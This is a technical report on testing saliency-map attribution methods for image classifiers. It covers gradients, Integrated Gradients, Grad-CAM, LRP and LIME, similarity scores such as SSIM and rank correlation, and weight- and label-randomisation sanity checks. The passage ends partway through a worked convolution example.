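# Testing the robustness and consistency of saliency maps for image classifiers

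## What saliency maps are and what a test of them can show

An image classifier is a program that takes in an image and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class it was trained to recognize, such as "cat", "dog" or "fire engine". The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. In most current classifiers, a neural network computes the logits from millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell why it made a prediction by reading those weights directly.

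A saliency map is a picture meant to show why a classifier made its prediction. It gives each location in the image a number for how much that location matters to one of the logits, and software usually shows these numbers as a heatmap over the photograph. Each class has its own logit, so a photograph of a cat beside a dog has one map for "cat" and another for "dog", and the two should differ. An attribution method is the procedure that produces a map from a model, an image and a chosen class. Dozens of these methods exist, and they often give different maps for the same prediction, which is one reason to test them.

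### Eight ways to make a map

Write $S(x)$ for the logit of the chosen class on image $x$, and $x_i$ for the value of pixel $i$. The oldest of the eight methods is the gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied to deep image classifiers:

$$M_i(x) = \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient at pixel $i$ is the rate at which the logit changes when only that pixel changes. Near the image, the network is approximately linear, and the gradient gives the weights of that linear approximation. Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient's absolute value and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel.

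Gradient times input multiplies that number by the pixel itself, $x_i \cdot \partial S/\partial x_i$. In a linear model, the product is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. But Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SmoothGrad* that if black is stored as zero, a black ball on a white background will never light up in the map, even when the classifier correctly recognises it. Edges in the photograph can also appear in the product when the gradient has none.

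Both methods fail when the logit has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is the common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Going from $x=0$ to $x=2$ raises the output from 0 to 1. But the function is flat beyond $x=1$, so the gradient at 2 is zero and the only input there is gets no credit. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$ (often all black) to the real one, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

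$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the one-input network, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the input gets the full credit of 1. In general, the scores add up to $S(x) - S(x')$, a property called completeness.

SmoothGrad deals with a different nuisance. Gradient maps are speckled, and Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivative jumps about over tiny distances. They moved from an image to a slightly noisy copy that a person could not tell from the original, and one pixel's derivatives swung widely on the way although the classification stayed correct. So they averaged the maps of $n$ noisy copies:

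$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M(x+\epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

They judged the maps by eye. Noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range looked best, and using more than 50 copies added little.

Guided Backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, alters the gradient calculation itself. That calculation runs backwards from the logit to the pixels, layer by layer, and at each ReLU it normally lets the signal through only where the unit was active. The guided version also throws away every negative signal:

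$$R^{l} = \mathbf 1[f^{l}>0]\;\mathbf 1[R^{l+1}>0]\;R^{l+1}$$

Here $f^l$ is the unit's activation and $R^{l+1}$ is the signal passed back from the layer above. The resulting maps are sharp, but they are no longer gradients of the logit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that the maps cannot show evidence against the class.

Grad-CAM works further up the network. The last convolutional layer outputs a stack of small grids $A^k$, each of which responds to some visual pattern at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each grid by how much, on average over its $Z$ positions, strengthening it would raise the logit:

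$$\alpha_k = \frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

On VGG-16, a standard classifier of the time, Grad-CAM produces a 14 × 14 grid. Software stretches this grid over the image, so the map shows soft blobs. Multiplying it by a Guided Backpropagation map gives a sharp map called Guided Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues showed crowd workers maps of images containing two kinds of object and asked which kind each map depicted. The workers were right 44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation and 61% with Guided Grad-CAM.

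Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), due to Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treats the logit as a fixed stock of credit and hands it down through the layers without gain or loss. In the basic rule, unit $k$ passes its relevance $R_k$ to each input $i$ in proportion to what that input contributed, its activation $a_i$ times the connecting weight $w_{ik}$:

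$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

A pixel's score is the sum of what reaches it. Positive relevance is evidence for the class and negative relevance evidence against.

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, make many copies with random patches greyed out, run the classifier on each copy and fit a simple linear model $g$ to its outputs $f$:

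$$\min_g \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ is the list of patches still present in it. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original, and $\Omega$ limits the number of patches in the explanation. The coefficients of $g$ form the map. A list of patches cannot explain some model behaviour, such as labelling every sepia photograph "retro". The copies are random. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method fairly robust to this randomness, while *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) finds sources of uncertainty in LIME that users should not overlook.

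The eight methods do not all provide independent evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes in its survey of the field that a common variant of LRP is identical to gradient times input on a ReLU network without bias terms. A match between those two maps on such a network follows from the algebra, so it does not support either one.

### Two pixels by hand

A model with two input pixels can be checked by hand. Let $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with weights $w = (3, 1)$, and let the image be $x = (0.2, 0.9)$, a dark pixel next to a bright one. The output is $0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5$.

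| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline (0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, grey baseline (0.5, 0.5) | −0.9 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

The gradient map is the weights $w$, so pixel 1 ranks first. For Integrated Gradients, the gradient is $w$ at every point on the line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, so the map is $(x - x')$ times $w$, pixel by pixel. Pixel 2 ranks first with a black baseline, while a grey baseline makes pixel 1's value negative because that pixel is darker than grey and has a positive weight. The values in each Integrated Gradients row add up to the change in output from baseline to input, which for the grey baseline is $1.5 - 2.0 = -0.5$.

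*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), the best-known paper on testing saliency maps, gives a different linear result, $(x-x')$ times $w/2$, because its integral mistakenly includes an extra factor of $\alpha$. With that factor, the black-baseline map would be (0.3, 0.45), which accounts for only half of the output. The pixels would keep their ranking, but the map would no longer satisfy completeness.

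### Why there is no answer key

All three rows of that table are correct, but they give different answers about which pixel matters more. The problem is worse with a deep network, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values and completeness supplies only one equation for all their scores. Wang and colleagues make the general point that many unknowns and a single prediction allow infinitely many solutions. Bach and colleagues acknowledge this for LRP, which they define as a set of constraints that different algorithms can meet with different maps.

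Choosing a baseline doesn't settle how to divide the credit either. For a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it sets the minimum. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, splits the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, admit that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

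Deletion tests check a saliency map by blotting out the pixels with the highest scores and seeing whether the logit falls. They are useful, but the logit may fall merely because the network was not trained on images with holes in them. Another test compares the map with a box that a person drew around the object. But a classifier may recognise a butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on, and then a map that marks the leaf is correct even though it disagrees with the box. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could distinguish between three sources of error: the alteration of the image, the model and the attribution method.

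They turned instead to axioms, properties that any decent method should have, and argued that these single out Integrated Gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims, and offers four replacement characterizations. Even a correct theorem would show only that one method fits one list of axioms, and someone who chose different axioms would get a different method.

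An experimenter can test a saliency map directly by planting a shortcut in the training data, confirming that the model uses it, and then checking whether the map marks it. Sarpong and Commey describe such a protocol for text classifiers. Without a set-up like that, tests have to be indirect. They check whether the map follows rules that any correct map should follow, such as changing when the model's reasons change and staying the same when nothing relevant has changed. Breaking a rule makes a method unsuitable, at least for tasks that depend on that rule, but following it doesn't show that the method's maps are correct.

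### Four properties that come apart

Stability is how little a map changes when the image changes in a way that does not affect the prediction. Responsiveness is how much the map changes when the model's behaviour changes. Faithfulness is how closely the map reflects what the model uses, and plausibility is how closely it agrees with what a person would point to. These are four separate properties.

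An edge detector shows why that is a mistake. It marks sharp changes in brightness in an image, with no training and no classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with real saliency maps and found that it strikingly resembled some of them, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. Given a photograph of a bird on a plain background, the detector draws the bird's outline. This is plausible, because a person would draw about the same thing, and stable, because the outline hardly moves if the photograph is brightened slightly. But replacing the classifier with one that has learned nothing leaves the outline identical, so the detector has zero responsiveness and could be faithful only by luck.

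A saliency map can also look implausible but correctly show what a model relies on. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine, and it reached only 82% accuracy at test time. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which the network was apparently using to classify the images: 78% of the doctor images showed men and 93% of the nurse images showed women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the class sizes the same, the retrained model scored 90% on a more balanced test set. A map centred on the white coat would have looked more plausible but hidden the fault. The skewed data and the retraining made the maps credible here, more than the maps themselves did.

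Instability, likewise, can come from the network rather than the map. If the network's gradient changes sharply between two images that look identical, an accurate map of that gradient must change sharply too. Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the speckle in gradient maps is an artefact or an accurate record of scattered pixels that the network relies on.

Even faithfulness alone depends on how it is measured. Selvaraju and colleagues compared maps with the results of masking patches of the image, using rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. Guided Grad-CAM did best of the methods they tried, at 0.261 against 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, though both correlations are low. Two years later, Guided Grad-CAM was among the methods whose maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random ones.

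The most confusing term in this area is "sensitivity". Sundararajan and colleagues use it for a desirable property, which is that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the predictions differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. "Max-sensitivity", a measure that Sarpong and Commey describe, is the most a map can change when the image changes by no more than a set distance, so a high value is a fault. Adebayo and colleagues praise maps that are sensitive to the model's weights, and in COSE, a metric based on ordinary image transformations, the word also refers to what this report calls responsiveness. Smilkov and colleagues call the maps themselves "sensitivity maps". Readers should therefore check whether the image or the model was changed before judging whether a method's high sensitivity is desirable.

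### From the claim to the test

Which property matters depends on what someone wants to do with the map.

| What the user wants from the map | Property it rests on | Test that bears on it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with debugging the model | Responsiveness | Randomise the weights and see whether the map changes | The map may change and still be wrong |
| Evidence that the model uses a spurious cue | Faithfulness | Remove the cue from the image, or plant one in training, and compare the map with the model's behaviour | Edited images may confuse the model for other reasons |
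| Reassurance for a clinician about a diagnosis | Faithfulness and stability | Both tests above on the clinical model, plus harmless changes to the scan | Whether clinicians decide better with the map |
| The position of an object, without hand-drawn boxes for training | Plausibility | Compare the map with boxes that people drew | Why the model chose the class |

The use in the last row requires only plausibility. Simonyan and colleagues used gradient maps this way, to find objects with a network trained only on image labels.

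The clinician's row is the most worrying. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a doctor who receives a prediction of flu, sees that the model counted sneezing and headache in favour and the absence of fatigue against, and uses her own knowledge to decide whether to trust it. This works if the model did use those symptoms. If the explanation merely resembles what a doctor would expect, it will reassure her just as much when the model is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues suggest a simple check for medical images, which is to assign the diagnoses to the CT scans at random, retrain the model and generate the maps again. If the new maps look the same as the originals, the originals did not explain anything about the link between a scan and its diagnosis.

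## How two saliency maps are compared

The check on CT scans ends with someone judging whether the new saliency maps look the same as the old ones. Most tests of saliency maps end in a similar comparison, but researchers usually compute a similarity score instead of judging by eye. They first have to decide whether to keep the sign of each value in the maps, how to put both maps on a common scale and how finely to compare them. Each decision can change the result as much as the choice of score.

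### Signed or absolute values

Negative values in a map from Integrated Gradients or LRP count against the class, and taking absolute values makes them indistinguishable from equally strong evidence for it. Consider two maps of four pixels each:

$$A = (0.4,\,-0.3,\,0.2,\,-0.1), \qquad B = (0.4,\,0.3,\,-0.2,\,-0.1)$$

They disagree about whether pixels 2 and 3 count for or against the class. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its rank and, if there are no ties, equals

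$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of pixels. With absolute values, both maps become (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), so every $d_i$ is zero and the correlation is 1. With signed values, the ranks from lowest to highest are (4, 1, 3, 2) and (4, 3, 1, 2). The squared differences add up to 8, and the correlation is $1 - 48/60 = 0.2$.

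The same thing happens with real networks. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, the rank correlation between the Integrated Gradients maps from before and after stayed high for absolute values but fell to about zero for signed values.

Keeping the signs isn't always better, though. The sign of a plain gradient shows only whether brightening the pixel would raise the logit, and it can flip when the same object appears against a lighter background. The choice makes no difference for Grad-CAM, because its final ReLU has already removed the negative values.

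In colour images, each pixel has three gradients, one per channel, which must also be combined into a single score. If the gradients are 0.5, −0.5 and 0, the score is 0.5 using the largest absolute value, 0.71 using the square root of the sum of squares, and 0 using the average.

### Putting the maps on one scale

Attribution methods produce values of very different sizes, so most comparisons normalise the maps first. Adebayo and colleagues scaled theirs to run from −1 to 1. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to dividing by the largest absolute value, because extremes vary a lot from map to map. They divide by the root mean square instead:

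$$\frac{A_{h,w}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h',w'}A_{h',w'}^2}}$$

Here $H$ and $W$ are the map's height and width. Suppose every pixel of a 224 × 224 map has size 1 except one of size 10. Dividing by the maximum shrinks all the other pixels tenfold, while dividing by the root mean square shrinks them by about 0.1%. Binder and colleagues prefer the root mean square to the standard deviation, which measures distance from the map's mean, because zero means "no contribution" in the methods they study, whereas the mean has no particular meaning. They accept dividing by the maximum when displaying a map to people.

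Dividing by a positive number cannot change a rank correlation, but it does change scores that use the values themselves.

### Resolution and near misses

Stretching Grad-CAM's 14 × 14 grid to 224 × 224 turns 196 values into 50,176. Neighbouring pixels in the stretched map have nearly equal values, so moving the map by two pixels hardly changes its similarity score. The same move can greatly lower the score for two fine-grained gradient maps. A coarse method can therefore look more stable than a fine one even when both maps have moved equally far.

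Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, studied this with top-k overlap. If $S$ and $T$ are the sets of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels in the two maps, the overlap is

$$\frac{|S \cap T|}{k}$$

One study compared Integrated Gradients maps of a flower photograph and a slightly altered copy. The top 1,000 pixels of the two maps overlapped by only 0.14, although the changes stayed within the flower. Widening one of the two sets to include every pixel up to one step away raised the overlap to 0.25 or 0.37, depending on which set is widened. Widening by two steps raised it to 0.40 or 0.62. The study found that without such a tolerance, random noise added to an image can seem to damage a map as badly as a deliberate attack.

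But the tolerance also makes chance matches more likely. On a 224 × 224 image, two unrelated sets of 1,000 pixels overlap by about 2% on average. Widening one set by two pixels in every direction makes it cover up to 25,000 pixels, half the image, and the chance overlap then approaches 50%. The real figure is lower because the top pixels usually sit close together, but a tolerant score still needs to be reported with its own chance level.

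The choice of $k$ matters because the overlap expected by chance increases with $k$. An overlap of 0.25 is the level expected by chance for the top 25% of pixels, but five times that level for the top 5%. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports overlap at 5, 10, 20 and 25%, so readers can see whether a conclusion depends on the cut-off.

### What the scores measure

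L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between matching pixels. It depends on the pixels' values and is a poor measure of whether two maps rank the pixels in the same order. For example, the two-pixel maps (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) are only about 0.03 apart, but they have different top-ranked pixels.

Histograms of oriented gradients (HOGs) describe the shapes in a saliency map. Software divides the map into cells and records, for each cell, how strongly the values change in each direction. The similarity score is the Pearson correlation between the two maps' histograms. HOGs usually treat opposite directions as the same, so a map and its negative have the same histograms.

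The structural similarity index, SSIM, comes from research on picture quality. For two patches with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{AB}$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{C_1+2\mu_A\mu_B}{C_1+\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2}\times\frac{C_2+2\sigma_{AB}}{C_2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$$

The first factor compares the average levels of the patches, and the second compares their patterns. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. Software normally computes SSIM in small windows and averages the results.

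Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, chose SSIM for their metric because it reflects human perception, and got similar results with Pearson correlation. They give SSIM's range as 0 to 1, but Nilsson and Akenine-Möller (2020), in *Understanding SSIM*, show that it extends down towards −1, because covariance can be negative. Signed maps cause a worse problem. *DSSIM* (2022), which adapts the index to scientific data, notes that means of opposite sign can make the first factor negative. If the covariance is negative too, the two minus signs cancel and the score is positive. With the standard constants for values from −1 to 1, a patch with mean 0.5 and variance 0.04 scores 0.91 against its own negative, even though every value has the opposite sign.

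The table shows how each score responds when the second map differs from the first in just one way. It includes rank-biased overlap, which compares rankings of image segments rather than pixels.

| Score | Every value doubled | Every sign reversed | Map moved by two pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman, signed | 1 | −1 | Falls, most for fine-grained maps |
| Spearman, absolute | 1 | 1 | Falls, most for fine-grained maps |
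| Top-k overlap, signed | 1 | 0 for small k | Falls, most for fine-grained maps |
| L2 distance | Large unless normalised | Large | Grows, most for fine-grained maps |
| SSIM | About 0.64 | Anywhere from near −1 to near 1 | Falls, most for fine-grained maps |
| HOG correlation | 1 | 1 | Small change if cells are large |
| Rank-biased overlap of segments | 1 | Low | Small change if segments are large |

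*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, also lists mutual information, normalised cross-correlation and earth mover's distance as scores for comparing maps. Earth mover's distance measures how far the importance in one map would have to move to form the other, so a small shift in position counts as a smaller difference than a large one.

### Why noisy maps look so different

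A test that replaces a network's weights with random ones rewards a low similarity score. Binder and colleagues proved that noise alone can earn one. Their theorem concerns two patches whose means are fixed and whose covariance is not negative. Expected SSIM, in absolute value, is then lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is for random noise that has nothing to do with the image. That minimum is no greater than

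$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

Covariance appears only in the numerator of SSIM's second factor, so if covariance is assumed to be nonnegative, that factor is smallest when covariance is zero. The absolute value of the first factor never exceeds 1, because $2|\mu_A\mu_B| \le \mu_A^2+\mu_B^2$. If covariance can be negative, zero covariance may not give the minimum, but noise still scores very low.

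The speckle in gradient maps is statistically similar to random noise, so after almost any change to the model, the old and new maps have a covariance near zero. SSIM is then low whether the change was large or small, and it cannot separate the effect of the change from the noise already in the maps.

Using a different score doesn't avoid the problem. Binder and colleagues proved the same for Spearman correlation, which is zero for uncorrelated noise. The mean squared difference between two maps, each first divided by its root mean square, is about 2 when the maps are uncorrelated and have means near zero. Such maps can't differ more than this unless their covariance is negative. In Binder and colleagues' experiments on randomised networks, the gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2.

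To check that high similarity scores are meaningful, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random Gaussian maps. They got an average SSIM of 0.00027 and a signed rank correlation of −0.00049. These results support the use of high scores as evidence of similarity, and also show that a meaningless map would get a score near zero.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove noise from the maps by averaging them over 50 noisy copies of each image before comparing the trained network with its randomised version. SSIM rose strongly for gradient methods and hardly changed for Guided Backpropagation. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, another standard classifier. So the noise that averaging removes explains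 only a small part of that gap. Binder and colleagues would use similarity only to decide whether randomisation had an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

### The constants in SSIM

The theorem's bound depends on $C_2$, which many papers treat as a technicality. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) gives the usual settings as $C_1=(0.01L)^2$ and $C_2=(0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the range of possible values. For maps with values from 0 to 1, $C_2$ is therefore 0.0009. Daroya and colleagues instead print the constants in the formula as $C_1=0.01$ and $C_2=0.03$.

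Take two uncorrelated patches with equal means and variances of 0.01. The first factor is 1, so SSIM is $C_2/(0.02+C_2)$:

| Setting | $C_2$ | SSIM of the uncorrelated patches |
|---|---|---|
| $L = 1$ | 0.0009 | 0.04 |
| $L = 2$ | 0.0036 | 0.15 |
| $C_2$ set directly to 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| $L = 255$, left over from ordinary image files | 58.5 | 0.9997 |

The patches are identical in every row. A reader who saw only "SSIM = 0.6" would think the maps were fairly similar, even though they have no pattern in common.

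Normalisation can have the same effect even if the constants stay the same. If one outlier in each map causes normalisation to shrink all the other values tenfold, their variances shrink a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001. With $C_2=0.0009$, the uncorrelated patches then score 0.82 instead of 0.04. *DSSIM* warns of this for scientific data, where values far smaller than the stated range push the index towards 1 even when two datasets are quite different. Saliency maps with a few bright pixels and a faint background can produce the same error.

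### Comparing regions instead of pixels

Sarkar, Bora and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps*, compared maps by region. Class activation maps are the family of coarse heatmaps that includes Grad-CAM. They cut each photograph into segments with an algorithm called QuickShift, averaged the map within each segment and ranked the segments. They kept the same segments for the noisy copy of the photograph and scored the two rankings with rank-biased overlap:

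$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|S_{1:d}\cap T_{1:d}|}{d}, \qquad p=0.9$$

The score is a weighted sum, over $d$, of the fraction of segments that the two maps' top-$d$ lists share, and the weights fall as $d$ grows. Swapping the first and second segments lowers the score by 0.1, while swapping the tenth and eleventh lowers it by only 0.004. The score does not depend on how bright the segments are, so a map that fades evenly to a tenth of its strength still matches the original perfectly.

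Sarkar and colleagues show two cases in which rank-biased overlap and a normalised L1 distance disagree. L1 distance sums the absolute differences between pixels, and the normalised version divides the change in the map by the change in the image. In the first case, the map's intensity changed markedly and so did the ranking of its segments, so rank-biased overlap was low, but the normalised L1 distance did not change correspondingly. In the second, the map hardly changed and the ranking stayed the same, so the overlap was high, but the normalised L1 distance changed a lot.

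They take this as a reason to doubt the L1 measure. Dividing by the change in the image may explain part of it, since a tiny change in the image can turn a small change in the map into a large ratio. Two pictures are not enough to show which score is better. Someone who cares about how strong the evidence is would not want a score based on ranks alone.

Sarkar and colleagues also checked whether their conclusions depended on the ranking score. They rated six attribution methods by multiplying stability by responsiveness, once each with rank-biased overlap, Spearman correlation and Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs that two rankings put in the same order. For adversarial attacks, they report perfect agreement between the three resulting rankings of methods (a Kendall's W of 1.0), but their published scores give 0.94, which is still close agreement. All three rankings put Grad-CAM++, Grad-CAM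 and HiResCAM first, second and third, and differ only in how they order the bottom three. Using two other segmentation algorithms changed the scores by at most 0.002, but they had matched the average number of segments, so this doesn't show what more or fewer segments would do.

### What to report with a similarity score

Someone who wants to reproduce a similarity score needs the following:

- **Values:** whether the maps kept their signs, how the three colour channels became one number, and which step came first.
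- **Scale:** the normalisation formula, and what happens to a map that is zero everywhere.
- **Resolution:** the map's original size, the size at which the comparison took place, and the method of stretching.
- **Settings:** for SSIM, the software, window size, $L$ and both constants; for HOGs, the cell size; for top-k overlap, $k$ and any tolerance; for rank-biased overlap, the segmentation, the number of segments, $p$ and the treatment of the end of the list. If the sum simply stops after 20 segments, two identical rankings score 0.88.
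- **Chance level:** the score of random maps under the same settings. Adebayo and colleagues give this, along with their SSIM window of 5 pixels and HOG cells of 16 × 16.
- **Averaging:** the number of images, and whether the result is a mean or a worst case. If 99 images score 0.9 and one scores 0, the mean is 0.89 and the worst case is 0.

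## Randomising the model's weights or its training labels

To turn a similarity score into a test, an evaluator needs a second map that should differ from the first. The simplest way to get one is to apply the same method to a deliberately damaged model. If the method produces the same map for a trained classifier and for one with random weights, the map can't depend on anything the classifier learned. Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea, one that randomises the weights and one that randomises the training labels.

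Both tests can only rule methods out. Every attribution method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave its maps the same. An invariance rules a method out only for uses that it conflicts with. Maps that don't depend on the weights are useless for debugging a model, but might still suit someone who only wants the outline of an object. Adebayo and colleagues point out that even an untrained network has useful structure, since other researchers have fitted a randomly initialised network to a single image and used it to remove noise or fill in gaps. A map that doesn't depend on the weights may therefore still reflect the network's architecture.

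### The weight test

The main version is called cascading randomisation, and it starts at the output:

1. Compute the map for an image and a class with the trained model.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again, for the same image and class.
3. Leave that layer random, do the same to the layer below it, and recompute the map. Carry on down to the layer nearest the image, when nothing learned is left.
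4. Score each new map against the original and plot the scores against the number of random layers.

The second version randomises one layer at a time and keeps the others as trained. It helps to show which layers' weights a map depends on. The cascade can't show this, because the layers randomised in earlier steps stay randomised in later ones.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the cascade on Inception v3, a network whose five best guesses include the right class 93.9% of the time on ImageNet, the photograph collection it was trained on. They divided the network into 17 blocks and randomised all the trainable parameters in a block at once. They also tested two small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The random weights came from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

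Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's layers were randomised. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed on any network or dataset, however many layers were random, and randomising single layers made no difference to them either. A separate demonstration used a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The Guided Backpropagation maps from this network and from a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable.

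Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomised. SSIM, HOG correlation and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the signed rank correlation collapsed almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The maps kept the bird's outline but lost the information about which pixels counted for or against the class.

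Grad-CAM passed less clearly than summaries of the paper usually suggest. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores were among the highest, close to those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed. All three would have failed if judged by SSIM alone. The smoothness of Grad-CAM's maps probably explains part of its high scores.

### The label test

The label test compares the saliency maps that two networks of the same design produce for the same test images. One is trained on the true labels. For the other, the experimenter shuffles the labels among the training images, so that a picture of a 3 may be labelled 8, and trains the network until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Because these labels are unrelated to the pictures, the network can only memorise them, and it does no better than chance on new images.

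A method could pass the weight test but fail the label test if its maps change when the weights are randomised but look the same whether the network has learned what a 3 looks like or has memorised random labels.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the label test only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke into disconnected pieces. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly this time but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input again kept the shape but scrambled the signs. The researchers thought an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

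The label test takes much more computation than the weight test because it requires training a network from scratch. The weight test needs only a trained model and a random number generator, which is probably why most later papers use it.

### Why the outline survives

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both include a factor that comes from the image, and randomising the model does not change that factor. Adebayo and colleagues tested how much this matters by multiplying the same image by two unrelated sets of random numbers in place of gradients. The structure of the image dominated the result, especially for images that are mostly zeros.

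A simplified digit, whose strokes have the value 1 and cover 20% of the pixels on a background of 0, shows how strong the effect is. Two sets of random gradients stand in for two models. Multiplying the image by each set and taking absolute values gives two maps in which the background pixels tie for the lowest rank and the stroke pixels fill the top fifth in random order. If tied pixels share their average rank, the rank correlation between the maps is 0.98, although the gradients are unrelated. If the signs are kept, each stroke pixel is positive or negative at random in each map, and the expected correlation is 0.

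A linear model with random weights shows the same contrast. Its gradient map is white noise, while Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives a noisy copy of the photograph.

Guided Grad-CAM may have failed where Grad-CAM passed for the same reason, since it multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. Changes in the Grad-CAM map only brighten or dim broad areas of the result, while the fine lines come from the Guided Backpropagation map, which doesn't change.

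### Why a single convolution draws edges

Multiplication by the input can't be the whole story, because some maps show edges without it. Adebayo and colleagues looked for the cause in about the smallest convolutional network possible. It slides one 3 × 3 filter $w$ over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU to each response and adds up the results:

$$l(x) = \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w*x)_{ij}\big)$$

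Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 where it is negative. Each pixel away from the border contributes to nine responses, so its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

The gradient in this formula depends only on which of the nine responses are switched on, not directly on the pixel's own brightness. In an even region of the image, all nine are in the same state, so every pixel there has the same gradient, either zero or the sum of all nine weights. Near an edge, some responses are on and others off, so the gradient takes other values and the edge stands out.

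The same thing happens in one dimension, where the arithmetic is short. Take a row of eight pixels, four dark and four bright:

$$x = (0.2,\ 0.2,\ 0.2,\ 0.2,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1)$$

Let the filter's response at each pixel be the next pixel, plus the pixel itself, minus three times the previous one. In the dark region the response is −0.2 and in the bright region it is −1, so the ReLU outputs zero in both. Only pixels 4 and 5 have positive responses, 0.6 and 1.4. Ignoring the ends of the row, the network's output is

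$$l = (x_5 + x_4 - 3x_3) + (x_6 + x_5 - 3x_4) = -3x_3 - 2x_4 + 2x_5 + x_6$$

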